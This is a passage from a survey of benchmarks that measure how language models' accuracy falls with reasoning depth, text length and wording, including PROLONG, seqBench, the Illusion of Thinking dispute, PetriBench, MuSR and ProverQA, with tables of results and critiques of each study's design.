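1. It writes a rule for the conclusion, often with two conditions.
2. It gives one condition a proof one level shallower than the whole, and each other condition a proof of random smaller depth.
3. It repeats this for every condition until it reaches depth zero, where it adds a fact.
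4. It adds a matching set of facts about other objects with one fact altered, so that the same conclusion fails for them.
5. It shuffles all the rules and facts.

Each program has one provable and one unprovable query. There are 100 programs at every even depth from 0 to 22, for a total of 200 queries per depth and 2,400 overall. A model that guesses scores 50%.

| Depth | 4 | 10 | 16 | 20 | 22 |
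|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules (median) | 9 | 95 | 666 | 1,820 | 2,425 |
| Length in tokens (median) | 351 | 2,543 | 17,059 | 45,870 | 62,071 |

All eight reasoning models tested were nearly perfect on shallow problems, but most approached 50% accuracy beyond a depth of 10. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well as the best model, GPT-5.5, up to depth 12, but its accuracy fell sharply between depths 14 and 16. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to depth 16 and scored 67% at depth 20.

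As problems got deeper, most models increasingly answered "unprovable", which is right half the time on a balanced test. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries, usually on the mistaken grounds that the program did not support some condition.

Many of the correct rejections had no better basis. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 of the unprovable queries at depth 22, but the summary of its reasoning identified the altered fact in only 34 cases. In 21 others, it cited a fact that the program supports as the problem. The remaining 29 summaries gave vague reasons or none, and because OpenAI does not publish the full reasoning, outsiders cannot tell why the model rejected those queries.

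The proofs are trees, and a solver has to check every branch, so Al-Negheimish and colleagues understate the difficulty when they call them "simple, linear proofs". If a model guesses whenever it loses its way, GPT-5.5's 67% at depth 20 means that it completes about 34% of the proofs. That would be an accuracy of about 95% per step over 20 steps, or about 99.94% per rule over 1,820 rules. The work grows so fast with depth that depth 10 here is not comparable to a ten-fact CLUTRR story.

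### Separating depth from length

Deeper proofs in PROLONG also come with longer texts, and the correlation is 0.97. A model might therefore fail at depth 16 because the chain is long or because the text is 17,000 tokens long. Al-Negheimish and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the scores, and it attributed nearly all of the decline to text length. They distrust that result because depth and text length are so closely correlated that their effects are very hard to separate.

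They therefore ran a second experiment with 50 programs of depth 10 and asked about conclusions at different depths within each program. In the Alice example, one could ask whether Alice may use the portal (depth four) or only whether she is verified (depth two), using the same text. Four open models answered 600 such queries.

| Depth | Original: length in tokens | Original: accuracy | Shared text: accuracy (2,604 tokens throughout) |
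|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 197 | 99.1% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 351 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 6 | 690 | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 1,329 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

Greater length alone lowered accuracy by about 14 points at depth 0, where the answer is a single stated fact. With length held constant, going from depth 0 to depth 10 lowered it by another 17 points. The two effects are also of similar size in the refitted statistical model, where a rise of one standard deviation in length multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.58, and the same rise in depth multiplied them by about 0.70.

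The experiment is less conclusive than it seems because it separates depth from text length but not from the amount of work. Deeper queries still need more rules in total. A shallow query in the shared text needs only a few of the rules, so the rest become a distraction, whereas the original programs contain no irrelevant rules. The experiment also stops at depth 10 and leaves out GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had difficulty only at greater depths.

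### A chain of 128 steps

A plain chain is one way to remove the branches. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave sixteen open-weight models rules of the form "if A then B", "if B then C" and so on, with random tokens as names, and asked whether the last item follows from the first. Most models scored close to perfect on chains of up to 128 steps. Adding as many as 128 irrelevant rules to a four-step chain lowered only some models' scores, perhaps because those rules were meant to share no names with the real chain.

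Taken at face value, this contradicts PROLONG, but the test is seriously flawed because the correct answer is "True" for every plain chain and every chain with irrelevant rules. A model that always answers "True" therefore scores 100% on these chains. Several of the sixteen models could also output little more than the label. Models that answer immediately struggle with four hops through remembered facts, so it is hard to believe that these models reasoned through 128 steps.

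The third part of the test strengthens this suspicion. Islam and colleagues added a rule that contradicts an early step of the chain and counted "Indeterminate" as correct. Models without special training for reasoning scored essentially zero, as they would if they always answered "True". Islam and colleagues suggest instead that these models follow the chain and ignore the contradiction. The prompt also never told the models to use "Indeterminate" for conflicting rules. Chains with one missing link, like PROLONG's altered facts, would have shown which explanation is right.

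### A rate for each step

The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark, from Chapra and colleagues, has three kinds of task, with chains of 5 to 50 steps in increments of five. Each model gets 40 problems at each length. In one task, a model applies rotations, shifts and swaps to a three-by-three grid of numbers. In another, it tracks the values of seven variables. In the third, it follows alliances and rivalries among ten agents, where each new link can imply others.

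Chapra and colleagues fitted the formula *p*ᵏ to each model's scores on each task. The table compares the fitted curve with the measured scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| | 5 steps | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables, fitted (*p* = 0.987) | 94% | 88% | 72% | 52% |
| Variables, measured | 98% | 90% | 80% | 55% |
| Grid, fitted (*p* = 0.929) | 69% | 48% | 16% | 3% |
| Grid, measured | 58% | 25% | 20% | 10% |

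The formula describes the variables task well. On the grid task, the measured score falls much faster than the formula predicts and then levels off. At ten steps, the measured and predicted scores differ by 23 points, more than the uncertainty of about 15 points in each measured score. A single rate per task is convenient, but here it hides the shape of the curve, which a test of many lengths is meant to measure.

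On the alliances task, the five models together got only 47 of 2,000 problems right. Claude, the best of them, scored 35% at five steps and 5% at ten. Each step in this task is much larger than in the other tasks, because one new alliance can change the relations between many pairs. The final question concerns only one pair, so it is easy to get right by luck. Of Claude's correct answers, 56% came after a mistake in the working, compared with 8% on the variables task. Checking only final answers therefore overstates models' ability most on the tasks they do worst on.

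We can learn little about current systems from these results. The five models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Chapra and colleagues did not test specialised reasoning models. They name this omission as the study's main limitation.

### Detours and irrelevant facts

Chains can be hard for reasons other than length, and *seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025) varies two of them separately. It describes a maze to the model as a list of facts, and the model must give the moves that lead to the goal. Some doors need keys that lie off the direct route, so the model has to make a detour first. The researchers can change the number of these doors, and the share of irrelevant facts, while keeping the path length in the same range.

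Irrelevant facts and detours both lower scores. On paths of 40 to 60 moves, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more than 70% of the time with no irrelevant facts and about 20% of the time with as many irrelevant facts as relevant ones. Its score also fell as the number of locked doors rose from none to five. Shuffling the facts barely changed its score. If a test lengthened its chains by adding detours or irrelevant facts, scores would thus fall for reasons unrelated to length.

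To measure the effect of length, Ramezanali and colleagues fitted the curve e^(−*L*/*L*₀), where *L* is the number of moves. This is equivalent to *p*ᵏ with *p* = e^(−1/*L*₀). Gemini 2.5 Flash had an *L*₀ of 85.7, which means about 98.8% accuracy per move and an even chance of finishing a path of 59 moves. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, had an *L*₀ of 1.6 and would fail more often than not on a path of just two moves.

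The mistakes do not fit that formula. If every move were equally likely to go wrong, an error at the fifth move would be as likely on a path of 20 moves as on one of 80. Ramezanali and colleagues found that it was much more likely on the longer path. The models most often failed by leaving out a necessary part of the route, such as fetching a key, which suggests that they plan long paths badly from the start.

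### What does a collapse mean?

The best-known result of this kind came from Apple in June 2025, and researchers disagreed about it almost at once. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 and 15 need 32,767.

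On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks. Around the same point, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room left to continue. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as a sign of fundamental limits in how these models reason.

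Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiment had measured how much the models could or would write. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows at most 12 or 13 disks, and one model had cut its answer short "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They almost always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm figures.

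The output limit cannot explain the failures at eight disks, because the 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues also argue against the possibility that models stop early to save space. They report that the first wrong move at eight disks typically comes after about 40 moves, whereas a model that stopped only to save space would leave a list that was unfinished but correct up to that point. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports that token limits were not the main constraint for up to eight disks.

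In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether output limits explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. It still failed at around eight disks. When two copies of the model worked on the puzzle in dialogue, they did worse and often moved the same disks back and forth without end.

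Lawsen was right about another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people have to cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. Some versions with six or more pairs have no solution because the boat is too small. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those cases, but they add that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could take 100 pairs across in a boat for four but struggled with four or five pairs in a boat for three. The larger puzzle needs many more moves, but almost any sensible move works. The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty when puzzles differ in how many choices lead to a dead end.

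Language models can also solve much longer Tower of Hanoi puzzles when the work is organised differently. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a language model handled one move. The system made several calls for the same move, counted their answers as votes until one was far enough ahead, and threw out responses that showed signs of trouble. To have an even chance of finishing without a mistake, a system can make at most about one error in 1.5 million moves, a far lower rate than any single call achieves. Voting can reach that rate because independent calls seldom make the same mistake.

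The main disagreement is whether solving a puzzle by writing a program counts as the model's own reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues deliberately exclude tools, comparing them to software in an exam on integration by hand. They add that programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data, so a model that writes one may only be recalling it. But many people will use systems with tools, and they need to know whether the whole system finishes the task. The two results are compatible, because the program for 15 disks is evidence that a model knows the procedure, and the list of moves is evidence about whether it can carry out the procedure unaided.

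Tools can also help models solve longer problems than they trained on. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports that recurrent models trained to search their input with a simple command solved graph problems with 1,000 nodes, larger than those in training.

### Newer models

*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both newer than GPT-5.5, on questions about Petri nets. A Petri net is a diagram of a system in which tokens sit in places and move when a transition fires. A transition might take one token from each of two places and put one in a third, and it can fire only when both tokens are there. The models must work out, for example, the fewest firings needed to collect a given number of tokens in one place, or whether the system can reach a state in which no transition can fire.

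There are 1,600 questions at each of three difficulty levels, and random guessing scores about 25%. The table shows four models at the highest reasoning effort tested.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.8% | 74.5% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4% | 90.9% | 77.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 95.3% | 80.9% | 56.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92.7% | 83.8% | 71.7% |

The four models score within about four points of one another on the easy questions. On the hard ones, the gap between best and worst is 36 points, and Claude Opus 5 moves from last place to second. Ranking the models by their easy scores alone would therefore give the wrong order for longer problems, and a two-hop test might do the same.

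Koussios and colleagues can set the size of the structure that determines the answer separately from the amount of irrelevant structure, but their three levels differ in several settings, so they do not vary depth alone.

The amount of reasoning matters here too. On the hard questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 31.3% at medium effort, barely better than guessing, and 77.8% at the highest setting. On the easy ones, the same change raised accuracy by only about 14 points, from 82.7% to 96.4%. The model's accuracy therefore fell much more steeply with difficulty at medium effort than at the highest setting. PetriBench does not include GPT-6 Astra or other models released since, so its hard questions may already be easier for current models than these figures suggest.

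## Can a benchmark vary language and depth independently?

A benchmark can vary language and depth independently if it presents each logical structure in several wordings and uses each style of wording at every depth. Statisticians call this a *crossed* or *factorial* design. The benchmarks below each cover only part of such a design.

### A worked grid

Suppose a program creates 100 logic problems that take two steps to solve and 100 that take six. Each problem appears once in fixed sentence patterns and once as a short story, with the same facts, rules and answer. One model answers all 400 versions.

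| Invented scores | 2 steps | 6 steps | Loss from depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 96% | 84% | 12 points |
| Story | 90% | 58% | 32 points |
| Loss from wording | 6 points | 26 points | |

On average, the four extra steps lowered the score by 22 points and the stories lowered it by 16. The *interaction* is the difference between the two losses from depth, 32 − 12 = 20 points. The two losses from wording differ by the same amount, 26 − 6 = 20. If the interaction were zero, stories would lower the score by the same number of points at both depths.

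Most existing benchmarks combine either varied language with short chains, as HotpotQA does, or uniform language with deep proofs, as PROLONG does. In the invented grid, these two combinations score 90% and 84%, so comparing them would make four extra steps appear to lower the score by only 6 points. The actual drop is 12 points in templates and 32 in stories.

Estimating an interaction takes many problems, because the estimate combines the errors of four scores. With 100 problems in each cell, the 20-point estimate is uncertain by about 14 points either way. Reducing that to 5 points would take nearly 800 problems per cell, or somewhat fewer if both wordings use the same problems.

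The accuracy gap between two wordings can also widen with depth when the wording does the same harm at every step. Suppose a model gets each step right 98% of the time in templates and 95% in stories. It scores 96% in templates and 90% in stories at two steps, and 89% and 74% at six. The gap grows from 6 points to 15 only because the errors at each step compound. A researcher should therefore compare accuracy per step as well. In the invented grid, accuracy per step differs between the two wordings by about 3 points at two steps and 6 at six, so the stories do more harm per step on longer chains.

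### Stories written around a fixed logic

Language models can now write the texts for such a grid. Sprague, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *MuSR*, used GPT-4 to write 756 problems of three kinds: murder mysteries, questions about where a person will look for an object, and questions about how to divide three people between two tasks. They made the mysteries in four steps:

1. A program creates two suspects and picks the murderer, who has a means, a motive and an opportunity. The innocent suspect has two of these and one irrelevant suspicious trait.
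2. GPT-4 breaks each of these facts down into smaller facts that imply it, then does the same with the smaller facts. Each breakdown includes one piece of common sense that the story will leave out.
3. Simple checks reject any breakdown that gives too much away, for example by using the word "motive".
4. GPT-4 writes a separate chapter about each suspect, and the program joins the chapters.

MuSR's mysteries are about 900 words long. Its procedure for generating problems has a depth setting, but the published problems of all three kinds average 10 or 11 steps. Those steps belong to separate trees for separate facts, so the longest chain is shorter than that. Each tree also appears in only one story. MuSR's problems are in natural language and their logic is known, but they cannot show the effect of either depth or wording.

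Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025) varied the number of reasoning steps in *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*. Their benchmark, ProverQA, has 500 problems with one or two steps, 500 with three to five, and 500 with six to nine. Each problem gives a model some facts and rules, along with a statement to label true, false or uncertain.

A program first builds the logic, starting from the conclusion and adding rules that lead to it. Prover9, an automatic theorem prover, works out which facts must be true. Llama 3.1 70B then replaces the symbols with properties that suit a background story, such as being a poet or a musician, and writes each rule as a sentence.

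Qi and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on easier versions of the same problems:

| Version | 1–2 steps | 3–5 steps | 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.2% | 79.4% | 50.0% |
| Without irrelevant facts and rules | 94.4% | 82.2% | 57.4% |
| Also with the premises in logical order | 95.6% | 87.4% | 62.4% |

Irrelevant material and shuffled premises together lower scores by 1.4 points on the shortest problems and 12.4 on the longest, so this kind of noise does interact with depth. However, the longest problems not only have more steps but also require reasoning backwards, from "if A then B" and "B is false" to "A is false".

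ProverQA varies language by giving each problem its own story. But each logical structure appears in only one wording, so the scores cannot measure how much the wording lowers performance.

### Grids that vary only noise

Other benchmarks test every combination of their variables but do not vary the language. *CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles that list several people and their attributes, followed by changes to apply in order. For example, one change is that the people wearing green socks now listen to electronic music. The solver must then give one attribute of one person after all the changes.

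Kaiser and colleagues can set the number of changes (20 to 250), the number of people and attributes, and the share of changes that affect the person in question. They tested 22 models on the 140 combinations of these settings. The number of changes mattered most. GPT-5 scored 100% with 20 changes and 76% with 250, while most models scored 20% to 30% with 250. Part of the drop in scores came from a limit on the total length of prompt and answer. At 250 changes, Gemini 2.5 Pro hit that limit in 268 of 350 attempts.

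Raising the share of relevant changes reduces noise but also lengthens the sequence a model must track. In a puzzle with 100 changes, a share of 5% leaves five to track and a share of 95% leaves 95. This may explain why most models did worst at shares of 25% to 50%, where they had many changes both to track and to ignore.

The main analysis in *CogniLoad* estimates a separate effect for each setting and leaves interactions to future work, although some already appear in the charts. The dip in the middle got deeper as puzzles gained people and attributes, and shallower as they gained changes. All the puzzles' sentences follow fixed patterns.

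*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varies depth from 1 to 10 and complexity across six levels, with 80 problems in each of the 60 combinations. The problems are about objects that change hands, and depth is the number of events that affect the object in question. The complexity levels add people, parallel chains of events and overlaps between the chains. These additions are all noise around the target chain, not changes of wording.

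Zhu and colleagues used the grid to decide what to train on. They first trained a model with 107 million parameters on problems with one to four events at the two lowest levels of complexity. They then compared 15 selections of cells for further training by reinforcement learning, all with the same number of problems. Selections that extended both depth and complexity improved performance in more of the grid than those that extended only one. When the task was to work backwards to a missing event, further training on average lowered performance in the cells it had not covered.

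The novel questions from Gupta and colleagues form a smaller grid of the same type, crossing the number of hops with text length. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* crosses hops with buried evidence, but it has only 41 questions, and its counts imply that seven of them have five hops.

Researchers can also try to separate the effects afterwards by running a regression on ordinary questions. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) estimates that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of depth within a task lowers scores by 1.6 percentage points. The same move in the amount of evidence needed lowers them by 2.1 points, and in text length by 1.7 points. Regression takes less work than building a grid, but it can adjust only for measured features, and this study did not measure wording.

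### The same logic in different words

The dataset in *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) comes closest to varying logic and language independently. GPT-5 wrote 30 logical structures of 8 to 16 steps, then rewrote each one for 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, giving 2,430 texts in all. The researchers built the dataset to compare what happens inside a model when it reads texts with the same logic, not to measure how accuracy changes with depth. The 30 structures span nine lengths, so there are only about three at each length.

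Large changes in wording can affect accuracy much more than small ones. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) reports a test in which each problem is a list of "either this or that" conditions. Models did about equally well whichever template the researchers used. When a language model turned conditions of the same kind into detective, spy or heist stories, accuracy fell by about 25 points on problems with a similar number of conditions. Detective stories were the hardest, probably because they are the most indirect. A grid that varied only the template would wrongly suggest that language hardly matters.

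Rewriting existing problems is another way to vary a benchmark's language. The method in *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning* (2025) finds expressions that recur within a problem and rewords sentences at the level of words, phrases or whole sentences without changing the logic. Repeated expressions show a reader which sentences belong together. CLUTRR also allows a comparison of wordings, since Sinha and colleagues tested long stories with both new and familiar paraphrases.

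| Benchmark | What varies besides depth | One logic in several wordings? |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR | The story, but depth itself stays about the same | No |
| ProverQA | The story and the direction of reasoning | No |
| CogniLoad | Noise and the number of people and attributes | No |
| Grid of 60 cells | Noise | No |
| *The Geometry of Reasoning* | Topic and language | Yes, but with few structures per depth |

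### Does wording matter more on longer chains?

The most direct evidence comes from *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, in which Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four models the rules of 35 games, including chess and checkers, in a formal language. The models received a sequence of moves and had to give the exact final position. The researchers then replaced names in the rules, such as "cell" and "opponent", without changing the logic.

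They compared three kinds of replacement. The table shows how often the two best models got the whole position right after five moves.

| Names in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4% | 59.1% |
| Random strings, such as "AoinIj6" | 64.3% | 41.1% |
| Numbered placeholders, such as "term12" | 58.3% | 42.7% |
| Unrelated words, such as "openvessel" | 52.3% | 31.3% |

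For both models, the gap between original names and placeholders widened as the number of moves grew. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 8.9 points after one move and 18.1 after ten. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that models have much more trouble tracking symbols over many moves without familiar names.

Compounding errors could explain this just as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores after five moves correspond to about 94% accuracy per move with the original names and 90% with placeholders. At those rates, the gap would be about 4 points after one move and 20 after ten. The measured gap starts larger and grows more slowly, so the results do not show that meaningless names do more harm per move in longer games. The calculation is rough because the scores are averages over games of very different difficulty.

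The study also cannot show an interaction for the weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B. It got only 13.3% of positions right after five moves with the original names, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

Changing names changes the language only a little, since the rules remain formal code. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) goes further by rewording whole sentences. It takes rules of the form "if X is A, then X is B" and rewrites them with the vocabulary of more complicated rules, such as "and", "or" and "for any", without changing their meaning. At five depths from 16 to 64, the new wording slightly increased the training needed, but the increase did not grow with depth. The wordings were still templates, though, and templates also barely affected accuracy in the test with detective stories.

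The interaction may also depend on the type of model. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) compares two forms of a task about personal relations. In the harder form, the model must work out whom a phrase refers to, while the easier one is purely symbolic. As the phrases became more complex, the gap between the forms widened considerably for standard models but stayed small for reasoning models. This is only indirect evidence about language, because the forms differ in what they ask as well as in wording.

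In *Semantic-Aware Logical Reasoning via a Semiotic Framework*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the reading difficulty of problems with different numbers of hops, using the Flesch-Kincaid grade described earlier. Each cell below gives the grade and then the accuracy.

| Hops | FOLIO | ProofWriter | ProverQA | RepublicQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.5, 52% | 1.7, 60% | 8.3, 56% | 13.0, 43% |
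| 5 | 7.7, 45% | 1.6, 46% | 8.4, 42% | 14.7, 31% |
| 6 | 7.4, 38% | 1.4, 40% | 7.4, 25% | 17.7, 0% |

In the first three datasets, accuracy falls while the text stays about equally difficult, so longer words and sentences cannot explain the fall. RepublicQA is Zhang and colleagues' own set of 600 questions, based on philosophical writing about subjects such as justice. Its text gets harder as the number of hops increases, and accuracy falls fastest on this dataset.

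Zhang and colleagues conclude that difficult language greatly amplifies the difficulty of deep reasoning. RepublicQA cannot show this, because its reading grade and its number of hops rise together. Testing the claim would require easy texts with six hops and hard texts with few, all with comparable logic. The groups of questions at each number of hops may also be tiny, since RepublicQA's accuracies at four and five hops, 42.86% and 31.25%, are what 3 correct answers out of 7 and 5 out of 16 would give.

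### Errors in machine-written texts

A model that turns logic into prose may omit or change part of it. When GPT-4 wrote a whole MuSR mystery from all the facts at once, the story conveyed only about two thirds of them. Writing in chapters raised this to 93%, and checks on the reasoning tree raised it to 95%. GPT-4 also judged whether a story conveyed a fact. In ProverQA, Prover9 verifies the formulas but not the sentences that Llama writes from them.

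Datasets written by people have errors too. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) cites a finding that about 11% of FOLIO's original validation set contains errors.

In a grid that crosses language with depth, facts lost from the stories would create a false interaction between the two. Longer chains have more facts to lose, just as longer joined questions have more links that can be faulty. Templates keep every fact, so the accuracy gap between stories and templates would widen with depth even for a model that reads and reasons perfectly.

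Researchers can check whether lost facts have made problems unsolvable by having people answer a sample from every cell. For MuSR, Sprague and colleagues had three people answer each of 34 to 40 problems of each kind. The majority answer was right 94% to 100% of the time, so lost facts made few of these stories unsolvable. But MuSR's problems all take about the same number of steps, so this does not show that longer ones would be solvable as often.

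### Prose that sounds alike

When Sprague and colleagues simply asked GPT-4 for murder mysteries, it wrote short, similar stories. The researchers measured how much the sentences of one story overlapped with the other stories, where 0 means no overlap. Overlap was 0.30 with the simple prompt and 0.25 with the full MuSR procedure, a modest improvement.

Qi and colleagues give the model a random name and a random keyword for each story, because models produce little variety without such prompts. This varies the topic more than the style, so if one model writes every text, the grid covers many topics in one author's prose. Using several models and some human writers, in equal numbers at every depth, would also vary the style.

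The writing can also depend on the logic. In the test with detective, spy and heist stories, genre mattered less when the conditions formed a chain, because the shared links made the stories more coherent. If a model writes clearer prose for some logical structures than for others, language and logic vary together, which a grid should prevent.

### Words that let a model guess

Models can rely on the meaning of words instead of reasoning. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the *content effect*, in which models, like people, judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds plausible instead of whether it follows. Meaning can mislead a model as well as help it. Świechowski and colleagues used one game whose rules leave out two restrictions that players would expect, and the models applied those restrictions anyway.

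Invented names prevent some of this guessing, as when Tao and colleagues renamed the people and places in MuSiQue's questions. But the game study suggests that no replacement is neutral, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's score differed by 12 points depending on whether the replacements were random strings or unrelated words. Removing meaning can also remove part of the task. For example, MuSR's mysteries depend on common sense that the story never states. A grid could include meaningful and invented names as separate rows so that researchers can measure the difference.

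### What readability scores miss

The Flesch-Kincaid grade reflects only sentence and word length, so it does not measure whether a detective story hints at a condition instead of stating it, although such indirect wording may be why models lost 25 points. The grade also depends heavily on which text researchers count and how they count it. Zhang and colleagues reported a grade of 6.62 for FOLIO, about a third of Chen and colleagues' figure.

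Zhang and colleagues also measured the variety of words. One of their measures roughly counts how many words a text runs before it starts to repeat itself. ProverQA scored 34.8 and FOLIO 33.5, against 11.3 for ProofWriter. By that measure, ProverQA's machine-written stories are as varied as FOLIO's expert-written problems. But the measure applies to one text at a time, so 500 stories in an identical style could all score well.
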